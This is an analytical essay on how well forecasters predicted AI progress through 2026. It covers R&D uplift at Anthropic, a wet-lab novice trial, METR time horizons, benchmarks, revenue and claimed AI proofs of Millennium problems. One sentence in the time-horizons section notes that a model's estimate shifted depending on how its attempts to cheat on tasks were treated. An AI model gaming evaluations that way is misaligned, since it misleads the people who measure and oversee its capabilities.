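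The word "uplift" may also have meant different things to different people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition: the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding, to make up for losing AI entirely. By that definition Redwood guessed 1.55 times. It also offered a simple formula for what such a speed-up does to AI progress when computing power stays fixed:

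progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

L is the speed-up in labour. The ⅔ is the share of progress that Redwood attributes to better algorithms, and the ⅓ is the share from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. An L of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and an L of about 5.3 makes it twice as fast. Redwood is unsure of the exponent, which strongly affects the results.

By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double the figure of a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought.

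METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Under Redwood's formula, that would correspond to staff working roughly four times as fast, which is a third of the speedup they reported but far more than Redwood had guessed for the earlier model.

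The estimate isn't a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check most of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, people who were sceptical of self-reports made the opposite mistake of expecting too little acceleration. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

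### Biology: a written test and a laboratory trial

In biology, forecasters erred in both directions within about a year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on when AI would reach various levels of skill. One such level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

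The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI to match the top team after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they forecast.

The written test measures what a model knows, but the biosecurity worry is that AI will help untrained people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a set of tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

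Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to forecast these rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians:

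| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), which is 21.8 points below the forecast. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 should have succeeded, and a result as low as four would have been extremely unlikely.

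The evidence against the ratio is much weaker. There were only nine successes in total, so the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and a true doubling remains possible. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

They pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. The virologists made the worst forecasts of the success rates but came closest to the estimated ratio, perhaps by luck.

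Unlike METR's developers, the participants who had AI lost some confidence in it, rating it less helpful in week 8 than in week 2. Those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Forecasters may have underestimated how fast AI would acquire written knowledge and overestimated how much of it a beginner could use, which would reconcile the two sets of forecasts. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. But the trial can't show whether the obstacle was the models or the participants' limited skill with them. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test for a difference.

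### How quickly the results date

A trial can show that AI caused a difference, and roughly how large it was, for the people, tasks and tools involved. Applying the result to others requires further argument, and the tools change before the results are published. Hong and colleagues held their last session on 22 August 2025, and their paper appeared on 18 February 2026. If AI's time horizons double every four months, they grew nearly threefold in between. A participant in METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite its result three months later.

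Trials also become harder to run as AI improves, because the half of the work that people must do without AI takes longer and costs more, and the people who rely on AI most refuse to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a way around this. METR gave all participants the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

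Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse. But the result measures the gain from one model to the next, so it can't be compared with METR's earlier figures, which measured the effect of using AI at all. It also covers only one task whose success is easy to measure, which is the kind that suits AI best.

After Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the laboratory trial, the median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Nobody seems to have published such a repeat yet. These forecasts imply very slow improvement, and similarly cautious forecasts for the written test had been more than five years too late.

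## Forecasts from the same years that were too low

The virology test was one of several cases since 2023 in which AI did better than people had forecast. AI has also improved very fast on some tests for which there seems to be no dated forecast. Those results are evidence of progress but not of a forecasting error.

In 2023, Jessica Taylor considered a puzzle that asks for 20 words containing exactly two double repetitions of a word and exactly two triple ones. She thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but probably not every similar one that people find easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records that she later graded this forecast false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

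### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, known as LEAP, since 2025. One of the panel's forecasts for 2026 was clearly too low, and another probably was.

The clear miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The panel forecast a 2026 score of 14% on its Hard tier, but AI has reached 33% on one problem set, 19 points above the forecast. Scores differ between sets, so the error might be smaller on another set, but the score there would have to be less than half as high for the forecast to be right.

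The other forecast was that the 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By May it had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecast will be right if the horizon grows by only about 10% in the nearly eight months after that, but it had recently been doubling about every four months. The forecast is therefore probably far too low, though the year-end figure isn't known yet.

The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But most of the panel's forecasts are for later years. The experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 2%, and to use 7% of the country's electricity, up from 1%. A low forecast for a programming benchmark is weak evidence that these forecasts of deployment and infrastructure are also too low.

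### Time horizons

METR's measurements of the 50% time horizon show how fast the tasks have grown.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

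From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, or one doubling every four and a half months.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood forecast in 2025 that METR's time horizons would double about every 170 days (five and a half months) over roughly the next two years, and would reach two weeks of work, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028. So far they have grown faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and horizons double every four months from there, they would reach 80 hours around the start of 2027, about a year before Greenblatt's date. His forecast still has a year to run, but it looks too slow.

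That calculation starts from a number that METR doesn't trust. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the tasks that METR has, so the result depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable for this reason. The estimate can also change greatly depending on how METR treats attempts to cheat, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

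METR has also revised its earlier values. It first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but the table's figure, from a revised set of tasks, is more than 50% longer. A forecast of three hours for August 2025 would therefore have been too high by the first measurement and too low by the second. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high. That correction matters less, because it equals little more than a month of growth.

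The 80% horizon is shorter, so METR can measure it reliably for longer. That makes it the better choice for a forecasting question, although METR will eventually run out of long enough tasks for it too.

### Benchmarks with no forecast to compare

Some of the largest jumps in 2025 and 2026 were on benchmarks for which there seems to be no recorded forecast.

| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
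|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% (November 2025) | 77.1% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The ARC-AGI-2 figures are for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver into small interactive environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them.

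GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every model. On the same day, ARC Prize also measured 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Only the lower score is comparable with other models' scores. Either score is a very large rise in six months, but neither shows that a forecast was too low.

The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, changed between the two scores. Epoch AI launched the tier with 50 problems and published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra's 97.6% on the new set is 42 of the 43, and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Removing broken problems that nobody could have answered correctly may explain some of the gain, but hardly most of it.

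Epoch AI's capabilities index stayed close to its trend over the same period. Anyone who extended that trend of about 15 points a year from GPT-5 would have forecast 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual value.

Steady growth in capability can produce both kinds of miss. Along the S-shaped curves that the index fits, it can take a hard test from a few percent to nearly full marks in about a year. Extending recent scores in a straight line gives forecasts that are too low at the bottom of the curve and too high near the top. That fits the 2021 forecasts for MATH, which were too low, and the later ones for SWE-bench Verified, which were too high. So whether a benchmark forecast is too low or too high depends partly on when people made it, and a run of low forecasts on new, hard tests doesn't show that AI is speeding up.

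### Hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models had exceeded the faster trend.

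A doubling time describes past growth and becomes a forecast only when someone extends it. But defenders planning for the coming year have little else to extend, and the two estimates lead to quite different plans. Doubling every eight months means growing by a factor of 2.8 each year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing by a factor of 5.9. A forecast based on the first estimate would have been too low by a factor of two within a year, and by more if the newest models are the start of a faster trend.

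A new model that lands above the trend line could be a one-off jump, and a trend based on a handful of models changes a lot when one is added. Still, the estimates have been too low twice, and respondents to the AI Digest survey also underestimated hacking scores for 2025.

### Revenue in 2026

AI revenue beat the AI Digest forecasts for 2025, and in early 2026 Anthropic's growth exceeded even the company's own plans, which were based on much better information. The French technology site Clubic reported in May that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, and that Amodei put annualized first-quarter growth in revenue and usage at about 80-fold.

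"Annualized" growth is what a full year at the quarter's pace would produce. The fourth root of 80 is about 3, so revenue roughly tripled in three months. The plan implied a rise of about 1.8 times, the fourth root of 10. Anthropic was therefore about 40% short of the demand it met, a much smaller gap than the eightfold difference between the annualized figures suggests.

The plan may have been less wrong for the whole year. At the end of 2025 the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion, of which OpenAI had more than $20 billion, so Anthropic had at most about $10 billion. If Reuters' source was right that Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, it had grown at least sixfold in seven months, a pace that would multiply it by about 23 over a full year. To pass tenfold growth by the end of December, Anthropic needs a run rate of at most roughly $100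 billion.

A capacity plan also reflects the risks of buying too many or too few chips, as well as expected growth. A company that buys chips for growth that doesn't come may go bankrupt, while one that buys too few has to turn customers away, which it can survive. Anthropic could sensibly have planned for less growth than it expected, so the gap probably overstates how surprised it was.

All of these revenue figures are unaudited. Amodei's is his own description as chief executive, and the $65 billion comes from an unnamed source. At the end of September, Axios reported, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion, only weeks after reports of just over $40 billion. The rise is so steep that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Better evidence on Anthropic should follow, because it listed its shares on 19 November and American listed companies must publish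 audited annual accounts.

### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous math problems. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve one of them in 2025. None did, so *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast false.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, a little over eight months after McLau's deadline. It had by then merged the o-series into its GPT models, so on a strict reading the system might not count. McLau's forecast was too aggressive, but it was much closer than OpenAI's own. In 2025, OpenAI had forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. If the result stands, that forecast was too low by more than a year.

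The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians didn't know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that they can. In its example, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while the total energy stays finite.

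OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on an unreleased model. They found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People chose the problem and passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them is enough. OpenAI claims to have solved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Most people discussing the problem mean the versions without a force, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and those remain open. Human mathematicians were also close. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had already used AI to help prove a similar breakdown for the related Euler equations.

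NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported in late September that mathematicians generally thought the proof was technically correct but could learn little from its 166 dense pages. However, nobody seemed to have announced an independent check of the proof by 20 September, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Such a check would have to establish that the Lean code compiles on a clean machine, uses no hidden assumptions and states the official problem.

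In October, a team led from Cambridge showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. In one lemma, for example, the written proof states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five.

In a simple example of this from the same paper, the team asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem without revealing the mistake in the original proof.

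Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* includes OpenAI's response that its models may have found two different proofs. On 20 November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still described the Navier–Stokes proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted. So outsiders have examined the proof and found no error that would invalidate the theorem, but no independent group seems to have published a complete check of the Lean code.

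**The Riemann hypothesis.** The Riemann proof has had a much more thorough check. Alpöge published it on 20 November only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, with a four-page note. With no written version, there was no mismatch to worry about. A day later the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria that a mathematics blog had set out on 12 November, before the announcement:

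- The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists had vetted its wording.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not an easier one. Two separate tools compared them and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some by outside programmers in other languages. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

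The check depends on Lean's own community, which benefits when a famous result uses its software. But the code is public, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate log in which all 175,187 modules passed. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two of his slower procedures were still running on 22 November, including a pass of the complete proof through Lean's official checker. The communities' statement lists that checker among those that had already accepted the proof. An error would be very surprising.

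The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), this is because the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A forecast that AI would win a Millennium Prize by the end of 2026 was therefore certain to fail, whatever AI proved that year. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

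It's harder to find a forecast that the Riemann proof beat. Anthropic reported progress on a related question in August 2026 and said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof followed within about three months, but Anthropic's statement may not have been an underprediction, because it was about particular methods. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, and if that approach was new, the statement could still be true.

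OpenAI claims to have made progress on a third prize problem. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The claim can't be judged yet because OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 families of smaller results, including answers to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many come with Lean proofs, but others don't, and it isn't known how many of the results will interest mathematicians. Even if most turn out to be minor, OpenAI's 2025 forecast of "very small discoveries"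 for the year was too modest.

In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each in computing. The Riemann proof is easily important enough, but it isn't yet a paper, a mathematician steered the work, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed what the proof cost.

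## Whether underprediction has ended

People overpredicted and underpredicted AI in the same years, and sometimes in the same survey, so a list of misses in one direction can't show whether the long run of underprediction has ended. Sorting the misses by forecaster and subject is more useful.

The table covers 21 forecasts whose dates have passed or that events have already overtaken. "Sellers" are people and companies that sell AI products. "Experts" include professional forecasters and advisory firms such as Gartner, and "crowds" are groups who answered a survey or used a forecasting site. "Over" means an overprediction and "under" an underprediction.

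Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. Anthropic needs about $12.7 billion in the last quarter to pass tenfold growth, and it took in about $17 billion in the third, so the plan was probably a little low.

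By contrast, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections and that its run rate had not moved in two months. The late September report of a run rate near $70 billion therefore looks wrong, or at least based on a different way of counting.

| Who | Forecast | Target | Outcome | Error |
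|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: Musk | AI smarter than any one human by end of 2025 | AGI | Not reached | Over |
| Seller: Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Everyday use | About half, even at Anthropic | Over |
| Seller: Krishna, IBM | AI writes 20–30% of code | Everyday use | 75% of new code at Google by April 2026 | Under |
| Seller: Tesla | Robotaxis for half of Americans by end of 2025 | Machines | Parts of two areas | Over |
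| Seller: Tesla | Several thousand Optimus robots in 2025 | Machines | Several hundred | Over |
| Seller: Pony.ai | 1,000 robotaxis by end of 2025 | Machines | Slightly more | Under |
| Seller: OpenAI | "Very small discoveries" in 2026 | Tests and proofs | Hundreds of results, one on a Millennium problem | Under |
| Seller: Anthropic | Tenfold growth in 2026 | Revenue | Probably a little more | Under |
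| Seller: OpenAI | Its own quarterly projection, 2026 | Revenue | Nearly 20% short | Over |
| Experts: 2022 tournament | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Tests and proofs | Gold | Under |
| Experts: biology survey | AI matches top virologists after 2030 | Tests and proofs | April 2025 | Under |
| Experts: *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Tests and proofs | 74.5% | Over |
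| Experts: *AI 2027* | $55 billion run rate for the leader, December 2026 | Revenue | Above $65 billion by July | Under |
| Experts: economists | AI saves experienced developers 39% of their time | Everyday use | 19% slower | Over |
| Experts: LEAP panel | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's Hard tier in 2026 | Tests and proofs | 33% on one set | Under |
| Experts: Gartner | 75% of firms create synthetic customer data by 2026 | Everyday use | At most about 22% | Over |
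| Crowd: AI Digest | 62% on Cybench in 2025 | Tests and proofs | 82% | Under |
| Crowd: AI Digest | 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Tests and proofs | 80.9% | Over |
| Crowd: AI Digest | $16 billion combined run rate in 2025 | Revenue | $30.4 billion | Under |
| Crowd: Metaculus | 64.6% on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 | Tests and proofs | About 38% | Over |
| Crowd: McKinsey respondents | 32% expect AI to cut staff within a year | Everyday use | 14% | Over |

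Eleven of the errors in the table are overpredictions and ten are underpredictions, but the forecasts weren't chosen at random, so these totals mean little. The direction of error differed little by type of forecaster, with sellers overpredicting in five of nine cases, experts in three of seven and crowds in three of five. It differed clearly by target. Seven of the nine forecasts about everyday use, physical machines and AGI were too aggressive, while eight of the twelve about test scores, proofs and revenue were too cautious.

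Two of the three overpredictions of test scores were for SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already approaching the practical ceiling. Krishna underpredicted everyday use because coding was the one kind of office work where AI spread quickly. The only AGI forecast in the table came from a seller of AI. Experts and crowds mostly gave later dates that haven't arrived, so it isn't clear that they would have done better.

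The signs of the errors also don't show their size. Pony.ai narrowly beat its target, while Tesla had reached at most a fifth of its forecast coverage eleven months after the deadline.

### How fair forecasters fill a list with overpredictions

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded 12 forecasts about 2025. Nine were overpredictions, one was partly right, and one, by Gary Marcus, was correct. The only underprediction was Taylor's own forecast about a word puzzle. But in the AI Digest survey for the same year, five of the seven median forecasts on benchmarks, revenue and public concern were too low.

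The forecasts answered different questions, which explains some of the contrast, but they were also selected differently. The survey included everyone who answered. Taylor's collection, which she calls a "convenience sample", includes only notable public claims, and she warns that these come mostly from people who already expect a lot from AI.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people each forecast whether a different AI milestone will arrive within a year. Two hundred give theirs a 60% chance, and 800 give theirs a 10% chance. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so 120 of the 200 likely milestones arrive, and so do 80 of the 800 unlikely ones. Treating each forecast as a yes or no gives 80 overpredictions and 80 underpredictions.

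Now suppose that everyone who expects a milestone says so in public, but only one in ten doubters publicly predicts that it won't happen. The public record then contains 80 overpredictions and 8 underpredictions. Someone who collects famous misses would conclude that people overestimate AI ten times as often as they underestimate it, even though this population made no systematic error.

Deadlines bias the table in the opposite direction, toward underpredictions. Nobody can call a forecast too aggressive until its date has passed, but a forecast is known to be too cautious as soon as the event happens ahead of that date. So every forecast for 2030 already known to be wrong on timing is an underprediction. The virology forecast is in the table for this reason. Some aggressive forecasts for 2030 will surely fail too, but they can't appear in a table like this for another four years.

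One defence against selective quotation is to grade everything a forecaster committed to at the time. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does roughly this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. The grader still had to decide which predictions were major, but this leaves much less room for selection than searching for memorable quotations.

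### Several misses with one cause

The 21 errors also amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence. Tesla's forecasts for Austin, California and half the American population, for example, were all going to fail as long as it could not safely remove the employee from its cars. Three forecasts that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail 12.5% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they depend entirely on the same software.

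Errors in crowd forecasts also share causes. After o3's sudden jump, Metaculus forecasters expected too much on FrontierMath, RE-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. AI Digest respondents' belief that companies would avoid reporting alarming results lowered their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI suspects the same belief lowered their forecasts of the risk level for biological and other weapons, but thinks the larger mistake there was underestimating how much a model could help people with only basic training. Reasoning models probably explain several of the underpredictions, including those for the Olympiad, the virology test and Taylor's puzzle.

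Under a standard formula, n errors with an average correlation of r carry about as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. The errors of 21 forecasts would count as 7 independent errors if the correlation were 0.1, and as 3 if it were 0.3. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is very unlikely to be near zero, because the same few companies' models decide most of the outcomes.

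### The case that AI now disappoints

Gary Marcus, Cal Newport, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor often appear together as sceptics, but they make different claims.

Marcus's claim is largely financial. On 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalled his 2023 warnings that companies using nearly identical methods would not be able to keep a technical lead, would fall into price wars and struggle to make a profit. He thinks all of this has happened, and that falling AI share prices show a bubble bursting. AI share prices kept falling after he wrote. *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had listed at $83 a share, dropped to just under $75 on 25 November.

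Anthropic's accounts support him less than they first seem to. It lost $104 billion in nine months, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that it took a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion this year because its convertible notes and similar instruments had risen in value. The remaining loss of about $10 billion is real but modest next to $33 billion of revenue. Its long-term commitments of around $900 billion, mostly for computing, are more worrying for investors.

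Even if Marcus is right about the bubble, that wouldn't show that AI progress is disappointing. An analyst quoted in the Irish Times attributes the fall in shares to higher interest rates, which make data centres harder to finance. The shares fell within a week of the Riemann proof, and none of the models had got worse. People kept using the internet after internet companies crashed in 2000.

Marcus also points to his own record, counting 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. But he scored the predictions himself, and some were that things would stay much as they were. *Review of past predictions* lists modest or nonexistent profits from AI models and very little American regulation to protect consumers. Forecasts of no change are usually right over a single year. His forecast that no system would solve more than four of the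 tasks from his bet with Brundage was riskier, and it held. He admits that he didn't expect high valuations to last as long as they did.

Newport makes a narrower claim, that nobody yet knows how to build the digital employees that companies promised for 2025. He concludes that people should respond to what AI can do now instead of reacting to predictions. But ignoring forecasts amounts to forecasting no change, which would have been too low on every benchmark in the table. Newport could fairly answer that he cares about work rather than benchmarks, and a forecast of no change has been much more accurate for work.

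In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that transformative economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". This is a forecast about deployment, so it could hold even if AI does well on every test. The commentator Richard Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, which makes the absence of growth, job losses and radical change in daily life more puzzling.

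Business surveys so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. But a forecast that spans decades could hardly be proved wrong by 2026, and people who expect a sudden transformation around 2030 would also expect little effect before then.

### The case that only promoters overpredict

The opposite view is that independent forecasters still underpredict AI progress, and that the famous overpredictions mostly show how company heads talk. The best recent evidence for this view comes from time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters and the public, like the LEAP experts, gave low forecasts of the 80% horizon for the end of 2026. The median was 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. Claude Mythos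 Preview passed the public's figure on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened on 20 April.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the 50% time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but the forecaster set the median at 24 hours to allow for faster growth, and the 20th percentile at about 15. Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in METR's March 2026 evaluation.

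These are strong examples, but both concern software tasks measured by one organisation. They don't explain why people with nothing to sell overpredicted in other areas. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast METR's developer trial, for example, were too optimistic by nearly 60 percentage points. Companies that sell AI have also been too cautious, as OpenAI was about discoveries.

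Salesmanship isn't the only explanation for sellers' overpredictions. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* (2026) suggests that Amodei updated too aggressively on coding progress, or at least on how fast it would spread. An honest forecaster can easily do that after watching a tool improve quickly inside his own company. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. If Amodei's claim is read as a forecast about Anthropic alone, it missed its deadline but came true within about a year of it.

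### The case that the sign depends on the target

Patel's remark that models are growing impressive on the short schedule and useful on the long one fits the table better than either of these views. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thinks the gap exists because models can't learn on the job as people do. If they could, he argues, there would be little point in most of the practice environments that companies pay for to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.

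Patel gives the example of a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was easy to train for. Patel agrees, but says nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark, but a job requires a hundred small judgements a day that nobody prepared it for.

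Patel also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that if organisations were slow to absorb any new source of labour, they would be slow to absorb skilled immigrants too, yet they hire them all the time. An AI as capable as a person would be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes. So Patel takes low use as evidence that the models lack something. Both sides expect modest effects today, but if Patel is right, the effects could arrive quickly once the models can learn on the job.

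*AI 2027* gives a useful check because the same people forecast both time horizons and uplift, and their model did much better on time horizons. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog was surprised, having expected the two to rise together.

Revenue is the hardest evidence for Patel to explain. People don't usually pay for something useless, so revenue should have grown slowly if Patel were right. Even the AI Digest respondents, who expected fast progress, forecast only about half of 2025's actual revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Epoch AI concludes that models may be becoming useful faster than either camp predicted.

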